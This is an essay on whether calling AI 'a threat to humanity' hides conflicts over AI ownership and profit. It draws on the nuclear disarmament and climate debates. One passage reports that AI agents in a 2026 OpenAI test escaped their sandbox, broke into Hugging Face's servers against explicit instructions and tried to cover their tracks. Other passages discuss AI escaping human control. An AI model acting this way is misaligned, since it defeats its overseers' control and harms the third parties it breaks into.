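# Calling AI a threat to humanity: who the "we" is, and whether the phrase hides conflict over who owns and profits from AI

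## What it means to call AI a threat to humanity

Researchers, company executives and politicians often describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity. Most of them mean that AI systems could one day kill everyone, or could leave people alive but permanently unable to run their own affairs. They worry mainly about systems that do not exist yet, above all superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of the best-known warnings have come from people who work at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

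Much of the argument about these warnings is over whether the danger is real, but there is a separate dispute about the word "humanity". Critics say it lumps the people who build, own and profit from AI together with everyone else, and so hides a conflict between them. Defenders answer that the word is accurate because extinction would kill everyone, including AI's owners.

### Existential risk

The technical term behind the phrase is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a danger affects: one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is either "endurable", meaning people can recover from the disaster or find ways to cope with it, or "terminal", meaning it kills them or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable,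 genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

In this definition, "global" describes the people who would suffer, so someone could correctly call a danger existential without knowing who brought it about or who was making money from it. The danger also does not have to be likely. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it could not have done so.

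The philosopher Toby Ord later gave a shorter version in *The Precipice* (2020): "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is his most obvious case, but he also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a dystopia in which people are "locked into a failed world with no way back". The dystopia matters a good deal for the dispute over "humanity" because, unlike extinction, it would presumably leave somebody in charge. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, explained in a list of questions and answers, quoted on the web page *Existential risk*, that by "humanity" it did not mean the biological species.

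In this report, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the AI debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose limiting "existential risk" to extinction because most of the debate is about extinction. The wider definition is more useful here because it includes dystopias, where it is least obvious that everyone would suffer alike.

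### The phrase in use

Species-level framing describes a danger as one to humanity as a whole, without dividing people by class, nation or role. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* is the best-known example about AI. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center, a nonprofit, released the sentence on 30 May 2023. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. So did people with no obvious stake in the industry, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, the Taiwanese digital minister Audrey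 Tang, a former UN disarmament chief and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, which was also building large models, had not signed.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that the outside signatories do not share the executives' possible self-interest, which counts against treating the sentence as an industry advertisement. But this doesn't settle much about the wording, since a climate campaigner with nothing to gain can still sign a sentence that suits people who do. The sentence doesn't mention who builds AI. Extinction comes "from AI", much as influenza comes from a virus, and the priority is "global", so it belongs to everybody without being assigned to anyone in particular.

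Companies also invoke humanity when they describe AI's benefits. In its Charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, and it is normally owed to particular people, who can go to court if the trustee breaks it. It is hard to see who could do that on behalf of humanity. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the versions in the company's yearly filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to one line, changed "humanity" to "all of humanity", and dropped any mention of safety.

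The warnings of September 2026 were much blunter than the 2023 statement. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who had not resigned from Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees are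 generally more worried, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026).

Hubinger's figure is his own judgement, and there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a better one. It also concerns future AI. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that he rated the risk from existing models as "low" and feared later systems that could improve themselves and escape human control.

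Some people suspect that these warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives some reason to believe him, reporting that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but someone trying to raise the value of his holdings would be unlikely to accuse both companies of gambling with people's lives.

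The posts use "we" and "our" for different groups. Coxon writes of "our lives", meaning everyone's, but names two parties who are gambling with them. In Hubinger's reply, the "we" who believe and the "we" who lack a plan are people at AI companies, while "AI" does the killing. Journalists covering the story soon used a single "we" for both the people developing AI and the people at risk from it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the public's question as why "we" are "racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us", although most of the people it could destroy are not taking part in the race. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* instead treated the same posts as a threat made by the company.

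The phrase has caught on. The Center's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll, with about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The two polls asked different questions, so they are poor evidence of a trend, and critics have accused the firm behind the later one of asking leading questions about AI.

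### Depoliticization

What the critics suspect is happening is what political scientists call "depoliticization". *A Renewed Agenda for Studying Anti-Politics, Depoliticization, and Governance* (Fawcett, Flinders and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for strategies that remove or displace "the potential for choice, collective agency, and deliberation". The idea was originally about governments. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) traces it to the political scientist Peter Burnham, who in 2001 described how politicians protect themselves from unpopular policies by handing the decision to a body that voters can neither see well nor vote out. The usual example is an independent central bank that sets interest rates.

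That kind of depoliticization moves a decision from one office to another. Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation* also lists a "discursive" form, which works through talk, and critics of the word "humanity" have this form in mind. It means presenting a matter on which groups have opposed interests as a technical or shared problem, and it can happen without moving the decision at all. It hides a distributional conflict, which is a dispute over who gains, who loses and who decides.

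Suppose a dye works empties its waste into a river upstream of a town, and the fish die. The mayor tells a public meeting that "our river has a problem" and that "we" must all help to clean it up. None of this is false, but the mayor's "we" includes the owners of the works, who kept the money they saved on treatment, the county that issued the permit, and the families downstream who drink the water. If the town builds a filtration plant, every household will pay for it through the water bill. Because the mayor has presented the cleanup as a joint effort, a resident who asks why the works shouldn't pay for the plant sounds uncooperative.

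If the waste were seeping into the one aquifer that everyone drank from, including the owners, "our problem" would accurately describe who was going to fall ill, though it would still be a poor description of who was dumping the waste.

### Five questions

The river example has five questions in it, and a speaker who says "humanity" can run all five together when the subject is AI.

1. **Who causes the danger?** In the 2023 statement it comes from AI, and in Coxon's post from two companies. Ord tends to make the species itself the culprit, "precariously close to self-destruction".

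2. **Who gains from taking it?** After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed the owners of its for-profit arm. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and investors the other 47%. People who find the products useful gain too, so a list of shareholders is only part of the answer.

3. **Who decides?** Ord writes that humanity's survival is "a choice humanity will make". He does so shortly after telling the story of a Soviet submarine in 1962, where the choice of whether to fire a nuclear torpedo lay with three officers, one of whom refused. Coxon's complaint was partly about this. As Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarised it, he did not call the companies' safety work fake; he thought that private companies should not be making such a decision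 alone. An essay in The Nation, written in reply to the 2023 statement, put the point more broadly: the public has "virtually no role in deciding what gets built".

4. **Who would suffer the harm?** This is the question of incidence: who gets hurt if the danger comes about, as distinct from who caused it. For extinction the answer is everyone. For other dangers it may not be. Franzen thinks AI unlikely to wipe people out and worries more about some humans using it to oppress and kill others, in which case the victims and the culprits are different people.

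5. **Who pays to prevent it?** Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause would cost investors money, and it might also cost a patient the drug that AI would have helped to find sooner. Other remedies would send the bill elsewhere. The essay in The Nation accuses Altman of favouring rules under which only firms rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI, which would fall hardest on his smaller competitors.

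"Humanity" may be the right answer to the question of who would suffer and a bad answer to the other four questions. Most of the disagreement is about how much that matters.

Critics claim that people who speak of a threat to "humanity" present a conflict over who gains and who loses from AI as a problem everyone shares, and that this suits the companies that cause the danger and profit from it. An essayist in The Nation argues that Silicon Valley itself is the existential risk.

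Defenders of the phrase argue that some dangers from AI, especially extinction, would affect everyone regardless of class or nation, and that correctly identifying humanity as the victim doesn't excuse whoever is responsible. In their view, the owner of an AI company has as much reason to fear such an outcome as someone who has never used its products, and both need it prevented even if they never agree on who should profit from AI.

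## The same dispute over nuclear weapons and climate change

The argument that the rich and powerful would suffer along with everyone else is older than the worry about AI. British socialists fought over it in 1980, when the threat was nuclear missiles, and academics later took it up over climate change. Those two disputes are easier to follow than the one about AI because almost everyone in them agreed that the danger was real. In the AI dispute, people often argue about the danger and about the word "humanity" at the same time.

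### Thompson and the "human issue"

On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, including Cruise missiles in Britain. The decision revived the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which had drawn large crowds twenty years earlier and then faded. The revived movement's leading writer was E. P. Thompson, a socialist and historian of the English working class. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, Thompson (1980) told fellow socialists that their usual explanation of the arms race no longer worked.

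In that explanation, Western imperialism had started the Cold War in pursuit of markets and resources, and the Soviet Union had armed to defend itself. Thompson thought that by 1980 it no longer mattered who had started it. By his figures, the two superpowers held 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, and were heading for about 24,000 by 1985. They had been able to destroy each other since around 1960, so it was hard to explain the additional weapons as serving a ruling class's interests.

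Thompson looked at who was asking for new nuclear weapons. In the United States, weapons laboratories wanted to try out improvements, the armed services competed for shares of the budget, and contractors lobbied for orders. Nobody in the Soviet Union made a profit from missiles, but Thompson compared the Soviet state to a badly run university whose engineering department has become so powerful that it packs every committee and picks the vice-chancellor. Each side's new weapons gave the other side's designers and generals a reason to want more. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, but together the steps led towards a war that would kill them too.

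Thompson called this "exterminism", which he defined as those characteristics of a society that "thrust it in a direction whose outcome must be the extermination of multitudes". He didn't mean that anyone intended the outcome. He thought the nearest comparison was imperialism, but that it differed in one important way. Imperialism has an exploiter and a victim, and the victim eventually organises and fights back. Exterminism "does not exploit a victim: it confronts an equal". He concluded that exterminism "is not a 'class issue': it is a human issue", because there was no exploited side whose victory would end the arms race.

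Thompson therefore wanted a wide alliance that included churches, trade unionists, ecologists, Labour supporters, East European dissidents and the Eurocommunists (Western communists who had distanced themselves from Moscow). His reason was partly tactical. Each government could control its own protesters by dismissing them as friends of the enemy, which would be harder if the same movement existed in both East and West. He thought talk of class war would split the alliance and help the hawks. He called comrades who insisted that the bomb was a class question "a falsetto descant in the choir of exterminism".

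Thompson expected an all-out nuclear war to destroy the civilisation of the northern hemisphere, but he did not expect human extinction, despite his term "exterminism". He thought Australia, Argentina and South Africa might come through fairly well and later colonise what was left of Europe. Bostrom would probably classify such a war as endurable if the survivors could rebuild. So even the "human issue" of 1980 did not threaten everyone equally.

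Some military planners envisioned a "limited" nuclear war, fought in Europe while the United States stayed out of range, and the new missiles suited that plan. Thompson replied that such a war would spread to Washington and Moscow within days. He was in effect arguing that Americans could not escape it, and he needed to make that argument because some of them thought they could.

Thompson also wrote about money. Boeing had just won a $4 billion contract for 3,418 Cruise missiles, and the estimated cost of another system, the MX, had risen from $33 billion to more than $100 billion in under a year. He described former Pentagon staff lobbying their old colleagues on behalf of arms firms. His essay shows that a writer can describe a danger as one to humanity without hiding who profits from it.

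Thompson's account was weaker on blame. The Soviet dissidents Roy and Zhores Medvedev, in *The USSR and the Arms Race*, doubted that ordinary Soviet people, whose country had lost twenty million people in the German invasion, would accept that the two powers were equally responsible. Mike Davis, in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence* (1982), agreed with Thompson that socialists had failed to produce an original analysis of the arms race. But he objected that describing it as a single runaway process, "exterminism", hid governments' strategic reasons for building the weapons. Neither objection depends on the word "humanity", and a phrase like "both superpowers" can also lump unequal parties together.

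### Harman's stockbroker

The slogan that annoyed Thompson came from groups such as the Socialist Workers Party, a revolutionary Marxist party in Britain. Binns (1980) called nuclear weapons a class issue in *Missile Madness*, a pamphlet for the party. Harman (1980) defended the slogan more fully in *Marxism and the Missiles*. He began by conceding that Thompson was right about two rival elites trapped by their own military competition, and that "the physical future of all members of all classes" was at risk.

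Harman disputed that the trap was new. In Marx's account of capitalism, a factory owner has to keep reinvesting his profits, because if he stops, his competitors will drive him out of business. The system traps him too, though he lives comfortably. During the First World War, the Bolshevik writers Lenin and Bukharin extended the argument to states. They argued that large firms expand beyond their home countries and depend on their own government's army to protect what they own abroad, so governments compete in weapons much as firms compete in goods.

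Harman applied the same analysis to the Soviet Union, which he called "USSR Ltd". He argued that Stalin's circle had exploited workers and peasants to build an arms industry that could match the West's, then sought more resources abroad to sustain it. On this view, the arms race was a competition between ruling classes that neither could leave, even if both could see where it was heading.

Harman accepted that the bomb threatened everyone, but he argued that it was still a class issue because people differ in what they would have to give up to get rid of it. A stockbroker who joins the campaign has to back a movement that Harman said "will destroy his profits". A worker may have accepted the government's case for the bomb, but he has much less to lose by joining and may already be fighting the same government over wages or hospital cuts. Harman wrote that some people's class interests "lead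 them to accept the threat to humanity (including themselves)". As with the polluted river, who would suffer the harm is a separate question from who would lose by preventing it.

This is a good reply to the claim that a shared danger gives everyone the same reason to act. The stockbroker has a reason to oppose the bomb, but he also has a reason not to, and the first may not outweigh the second. People routinely risk their own lives when avoiding the risk would be expensive.

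Harman's plan for the movement is less convincing. He thought CND had failed the first time because it had no force behind it that could stop the bomb makers. A Labour Party conference had voted against the bomb, but too few members cared enough to make the party act on it. Now Thompson seemed ready to repeat the mistake. In his pamphlet *Protest and Survive* (1980), he had suggested starting the campaign at Oxford and Cambridge because they were close to the planned missile bases. Harman pointed out that Britain had 12 million trade unionists and only 45,000 university dons. He wanted a movement open to everyone but built on workers, with a disciplined revolutionary party inside it.

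His main evidence was the First World War, which he argued ended when Russian and then German workers and soldiers refused to go on. The organiser Richard Müller needed four years in the Berlin factories to build a movement that could act. But those workers were rebelling against a war that was already making them hungry. A nuclear war would not last four years, and Thompson put the flight time of a missile between continents at about ten minutes. Harman himself said that most British workers had been indifferent to CND the first time round. He predicted that the economic crisis would change that, since the government was now cutting schools and housing while spending more on arms, but some workers had jobs in the arms factories.

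The argument continued as the movement grew. When at least a quarter of a million people marched in London in October 1981, Socialist Worker's *An Open Letter to EP Thompson* (1981) appeared under the heading "Why We Need a Revolution to Stop the Bomb". Thompson declined to reply. Six years later, without a workers' revolution to force them, the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty to scrap the Cruise missiles in Europe and the Soviet SS-20s. The collision that Thompson expected within two decades never happened. The two ruling groups had been able to agree to give up at least one class of weapon. People still disagree about how much the marches contributed to the treaty, so it doesn't show which coalition was the right one.

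### Williams in between

The critic Raymond Williams joined the dispute at the end of 1980 with *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*. He was friendly to Thompson but distrusted the idea of weapons that multiply by themselves. Thompson had borrowed Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists, and had asked what sort of society the missile factories would give. Williams asked who "gave us" the mills and the factories. Governments that were already burning cities from the air, and wanted to do it more thoroughly, had "consciously sought and developed" the atomic bomb, and later governments went on choosing and paying for its successors.

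Williams also doubted that repeatedly describing the horror would help the movement much. "Nobody is quicker to agree about these horrors", he wrote, than the people running the arms race, who take them as proof that their side needs a deterrent. People can agree completely about how bad a nuclear war would be and still disagree about whether to build another missile.

Williams still did not want to replace the broad campaign with a narrower one. At the end of the essay, he welcomed the growth of movements "on the most general human grounds" and said socialists should not use the peace campaign for partisan ends. But he thought those grounds were a beginning, and that socialists should bring something of their own to the alliance, including solidarity with people in the Third World whom the world economy kept hungry, because "it is necessary to build more than peace".

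This is probably the most attractive of the three positions, but it has a practical difficulty that Williams only partly faced. Some bishop or Conservative pacifist may disagree with any given extra demand. Williams admitted that his proposal could seem only to add to the movement's burdens, but replied that refusal alone would never be strong enough. That may be true, but he didn't say what to do when the extra demands drive people away.

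Thompson's emphasis shifted a little. *Beyond the Cold War* (Thompson, 1982) described the Cold War as a habit that material interests on each side kept going. This is closer to Harman's view than the phrase "a human issue" sounds, although Thompson still supported the broad alliance.

### Lifeboats for the rich

The climate dispute began with Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian of India and of empire who had spent twenty-five years reading critics of capitalism and found that they had not prepared him for global warming. *The climate of history* (2009) starts from the scientific finding that people now change the climate of the whole planet. Some scientists call the period in which humans have had this power the Anthropocene. Earlier historians had treated the climate as a more or less fixed backdrop.

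Chakrabarty argued that a history of capitalism could explain much of how this happened, but not all of what was at stake. Farming began about ten thousand years ago, after the last ice age, when the climate settled into a range in which grasses like wheat and barley grew well. People didn't create that climate, but every later society has relied on it. The socialist economies of the twentieth century depended on it as much as the capitalist ones did, and burned fossil fuel just as readily. He thought that to understand why warming is dangerous, people have to see themselves as one species among others, with physical limits that don't depend on who owns industry.

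He raised the objection he expected from the left, that talk of "species" or "mankind" hides capitalism and empire and unfairly includes the world's poor, who have emitted so little. He conceded most of it. He agreed that nothing in human nature had made the use of coal and oil inevitable, and he did not deny the part that the rich, mainly Western countries had played. Nor did he object to poorer countries' demand for "common but differentiated responsibility", under which every country has to act but some owe more than others.

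Near the end, Chakrabarty wrote that climate change would make inequality worse and that some people would gain from it for a time. But in the line that drew the most criticism, he said that unlike an ordinary crisis of capitalism, it offered "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". As evidence he mentioned the drought in Australia and recent fires in wealthy parts of California.

Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, attacked the wider Anthropocene story as well as the lifeboat claim. In the version they criticised, the burning of fossil fuel goes back to traits that humans acquired in evolution, above all the ability to handle fire. They replied that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They thought the species story was bad analysis and also got in the way of doing anything about the problem. (The geographer Erik Swyngedouw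 makes a related complaint, that talk of a common climate threat takes the politics out of the subject.)

This is surely right about causes, but it is a stronger objection to the scientists' story than to Chakrabarty, who had already said that people "stumbled" into the Anthropocene through industry. The lifeboat objection applies directly to him. A fire in a rich neighbourhood shows that rich people can lose their houses, but they may still be able to escape. Jessica Barnes, one of the critics Chakrabarty (2016) later answered in *Whose Anthropocene?*, observed that wealthy households are more likely to have insurance, fire protection and a car to leave in. Another critic, Kathleen McAfee, cited Malm and Hornborg and wrote that the rich may face the same storms but "they do have lifeboats".

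In 2016 Chakrabarty still defended his position, but with a more modest claim. Rich and poor "are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected", he wrote, and the poor would suffer most for now. He thought his critics were treating warming like a recession that the wealthy could ride out. The climate might instead pass a tipping point, and extreme warming with mass extinctions would be bad for everybody. He added that a collapse in the world's population would deprive global capitalism of the cheap labour it depends on. He found it ironic that left-wing scholars shared the assumption of some rich people that they can always buy their way out.

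Chakrabarty also argued that if only the poor were going to suffer, rich countries would have no reason to act unless the poor were strong enough to force them. "Rich nations were never known for their altruism!" he said. Telling them that their own descendants are in danger gives them a self-interested reason to act. McAfee wanted a movement uniting the many people whom warming and capitalism impoverish. Chakrabarty wished her well and said that the crisis called for "even broader solidarity".

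This argument has some merit, but it supports less than he claims. The rich would have a useful motive if they were in danger, but that isn't evidence that they are. Even if warming hurts them, they have to expect to lose more from it than they would by giving up fossil fuel, and to care about losses that may fall mostly on their grandchildren. An oil company's shareholder could agree with all of Chakrabarty's 2016 essay, buy a house on higher ground and keep the shares. Harman's stockbroker was in much the same position, even though his danger was more immediate.

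### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

None of the main figures in these disputes thought that people were to blame for a danger just because it could harm them. Thompson, who called the bomb a human issue, also gave the price of Boeing's contract, and Harman agreed that the bomb could kill the stockbroker even though he called it a class issue. Someone can therefore say that AI threatens humanity without blaming humanity for it, and blaming the companies does not refute the claim that everyone is in danger.

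Harman's picture of the trapped capitalist fits AI better than it fitted missiles. He had to draw on Lenin and Bukharin to extend his argument from firms competing for customers to states competing in warheads, and, as Thompson pointed out, the state is always the customer for nuclear weapons. Frontier AI companies compete with one another directly. One that stops on its own can expect to lose business and investors to the others, which is at least part of what Coxon meant when he described OpenAI and Anthropic as "racing".

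The chief executives of three of these companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept building AI. Harman would have recognised them as people whose interests lead them to accept a threat to themselves, and Williams had already seen how little people commit to when they agree about horrors. More charitably, an executive may think the risk is small, or that a less careful rival would take his place. Still, this record suggests that sharing the danger is not enough to make someone stop. Harman also allowed that individuals on the other side could break with it and come over, and Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, is a fair example.

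The nuclear comparison is weaker in other respects. Missiles are useful only for war and the threat of war, but AI may help to find drugs, so stopping it would hurt many people who own no part of it. Exterminism also needed two enemies arming against each other. Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims people did not intend and can no longer be corrected or stopped, could begin inside one company with no rivals. A treaty to end the AI race would give researchers more time, but it would not by itself make superintelligence safe, whereas scrapping a missile removes the danger from that missile. Everyone in 1980 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so Harman could grant the nuclear danger in a sentence, but many critics of the AI warnings don't grant the danger from AI.

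Malm and Hornborg's point about who causes climate change applies easily to AI. Billions of people burn at least a little fossil fuel, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so it is even less accurate to say that "humanity" is causing the danger from AI.

The lifeboat argument applies only partly to AI. Money buys some protection against most levels of climate damage, but it would buy none if AI killed everyone. Chakrabarty's sentence of 2009 would then be literally true, as it may never be of the climate. Some other dangers from AI would leave certain people a way out. Chakrabarty also had to appeal to the grandchildren of the rich, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, when most of today's AI executives would expect to be alive. Self-interest should therefore be a stronger motive for action on AI than on climate, although the signatures of 2023 suggest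 that it has limits.

One of Chakrabarty's reasons may not apply to AI. He thought the rich would suffer from a collapse of the poor because capital needs poor people's labour. If AI systems could do that work, their owners would no longer need people to do it. In a dystopia where a few people controlled such systems, the misery of everyone else might do them little harm, and appealing to their self-interest would then be pointless. A campaign against extinction could reasonably try to recruit the owners of AI companies, but a campaign against that dystopia may have to stop some of them.

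## The critics' case: "humanity" hides who owns and profits

The theory behind the critics' case comes from *Apocalypse Forever?*, a 2010 article by the geographer Erik Swyngedouw about how politicians and campaigners talked about global warming. Swyngedouw accepted that warming was real and dangerous, but he objected to how easily everyone seemed to agree about it when stopping it would burden some people far more than others.

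### Carbon dioxide as the enemy

Swyngedouw thought the agreement rested on describing the threat as universal. *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change*, a shorter version from 2013, quotes Prince Charles telling a state dinner in Chile that doing nothing would have severe consequences "for every person on this earth". This description made humanity as a whole the victim, even though miners, shareholders and farmers might want quite different things. It also made the enemy a gas rather than a group of people. Since nobody can bargain with a gas or vote it out of office, dealing with it was left to experts, who set targets, chose technologies and designed carbon markets.

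Trade in carbon futures and options on the European climate exchange grew from nothing in 2005 to more than three billion tons in June 2010. Traders could make money from the remedy while the power stations kept the same owners. Swyngedouw thought people still argued, but only about which technology to use, how soon, and who should run it. In his view, everyone said that society had to change radically, but in such a way "that nothing really has to change". He called this depoliticization.

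*Fetishisms of Apocalypse*, an essay on climate politics in The Occupied Times, objected more bluntly to treating humanity as a single victim. It argued that a big enough catastrophe makes the differences between "hotel room cleaners and hedge fund managers" seem irrelevant. Its example was Bill McKibben, a climate writer who described the struggle as one between human beings and "physics and chemistry", and who later signed the 2023 statement on AI.

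McKibben is an awkward example, though, because he talked about human beings in general and still named an adversary. He led a campaign to get universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Swyngedouw also overstated the agreement when he wrote of a "virtually unchallenged consensus" on the need for sustainability, since many American politicians at the time denied that people were warming the planet at all. His account fits official speeches and conferences better than it fits the climate movement.

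### The argument about AI

Critics of the AI warnings make much the same argument. They seldom set it out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People who call AI a threat to humanity name AI as the cause of the danger and everyone as its victim.
2. A few companies build the most capable AI, and their owners' interests conflict with those of other people, such as the workers it replaces and the residents who live beside its data centres.
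3. Listeners who hear only about AI and humanity tend to overlook this conflict, and to see AI as a technical problem for experts to solve.
4. The experts they turn to mostly work for the same companies, or used to.
5. Therefore, calling AI a threat to humanity hides a conflict over who owns and profits from AI, and helps the owners stay in control of it.

Few people would deny that owners and workers have some opposed interests. The weakest claim is the one about what listeners overlook, because it is about psychology and the critics support it mainly by examining words.

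### A machine that "goes rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips reported that the agents had been explicitly told not to use the web and that they tried to cover their tracks.

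Many people called this AI "going rogue". In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Atal Ahmadzai (2026) argued that such language excuses OpenAI. In his view, the company should have been explaining its own failures, such as flawed protocols and overly ambitious goals, and the lack of outside checks on its race with competitors. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) likewise argued that people treated the breach as a quirk of the model's behaviour when they could have examined it under the ordinary rules on product safety and cybersecurity.

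Luccioni and LaCroix blame the word "AI". People use it for chatbots, climate models, whole data centres and superintelligences that nobody has built, which makes it easy to picture a single thing that acts by itself. Luccioni and LaCroix think both executives and protesters make this mistake, and that a placard with a killer robot on it therefore helps the companies' marketing.

Using "AI" for many different systems also lets an executive defend one by citing the benefits of another. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a 2026 interview that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" for some years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the programs most useful for climate science are mostly small ones that make predictions. The large language models that companies are building new data centres for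 have little proven use in that work.

To illustrate how AI companies talk, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines in *Dear AI Companies* that Ford announces its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and says it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. People would presumably ask why Ford was still selling the trucks, rather than discuss the threat that trucks pose to humanity.

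The critics are right about responsibility, but they sometimes write as if the AI had done nothing. OpenAI's agents did something that nobody at OpenAI had told them to do, and leaving that out makes an account less accurate. It doesn't excuse the company much, because OpenAI is still responsible for how well it contains its agents, just as a zoo is responsible for the height of its fence when a tiger climbs out.

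### Everyone on the same side

Luccioni and LaCroix use the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic to explain why AI is said to endanger a single "humanity". In a moral panic, newspapers and politicians exaggerate a small incident and cast a marginal group as "folk devils" who threaten society, and everyone else unites against them. Luccioni and LaCroix think the fear of AI follows this pattern, except that the heads of AI companies help to start the panic and the folk devil is an imagined machine. With a machine as the common enemy, every human being counts as part of the threatened "us", including the people who own the machine.

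The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), said that AI companies promise investors an AI that can do your job, so that your boss can fire you, keep half of your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. He said that the investment bank Morgan Stanley valued this story at $13 trillion. It may not come true, since a firm could use AI and keep its staff. But a warning that AI threatens "us" puts the worker, the boss and the AI company on the same side, even though in this story the other two gain what the worker loses.

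AI has already divided people in other ways. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices plan their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. It also describes content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, who look at images of violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. These moderators earn a fraction of a Silicon Valley salary, and many suffer psychological trauma. O'Sullivan calls them the hidden labour force behind "AI safety", which usually means protecting humanity from a future machine.

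### Politics as engineering

AI companies usually respond to the danger with alignment research. O'Sullivan objects that treating alignment as the central problem assumes "the challenge is technical rather than political". Luccioni and LaCroix call this kind of thinking "symptomatic reductionism". People try to fix the most visible symptom of a social problem, such as a badly behaved program, without addressing the disputes over who owns the training data, who gets the electricity and water, and who receives the profits.

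President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, made companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This measure resembles carbon dioxide in Swyngedouw's argument, because experts can measure either quantity and officials can write it into a rule without identifying who owns or profits from the activity being regulated. O’Sullivan acknowledges that the order also mentioned labour, civil rights and competition, but he objects that its firmest requirements concerned the largest models and the dangers of future ones.

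The critics have a strong argument here, because an aligned AI still has to serve somebody. Suppose engineers solved alignment completely, and a warehouse firm told its perfectly obedient system to cut every worker's breaks by a minute. The system would do exactly what its owner intended. O'Sullivan also mentions Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company releases nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde into the air. Musk has warned for years that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but better alignment would not reduce this pollution.

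Even if the critics are right about who owns and profits from AI, alignment is still an engineering problem as well as a political one. If the workers owned the AI company and shared its profits equally, they could still build a superintelligence they could not control. Solving either problem would leave the other unsolved.

### The builders as guardians

If the danger is technical, the people who understand the technology seem the right ones to handle it. O'Sullivan thinks AI executives have used this reasoning to present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who know something terrible and must bear the responsibility for it. That role requires large investments, little regulation and a small number of decision-makers.

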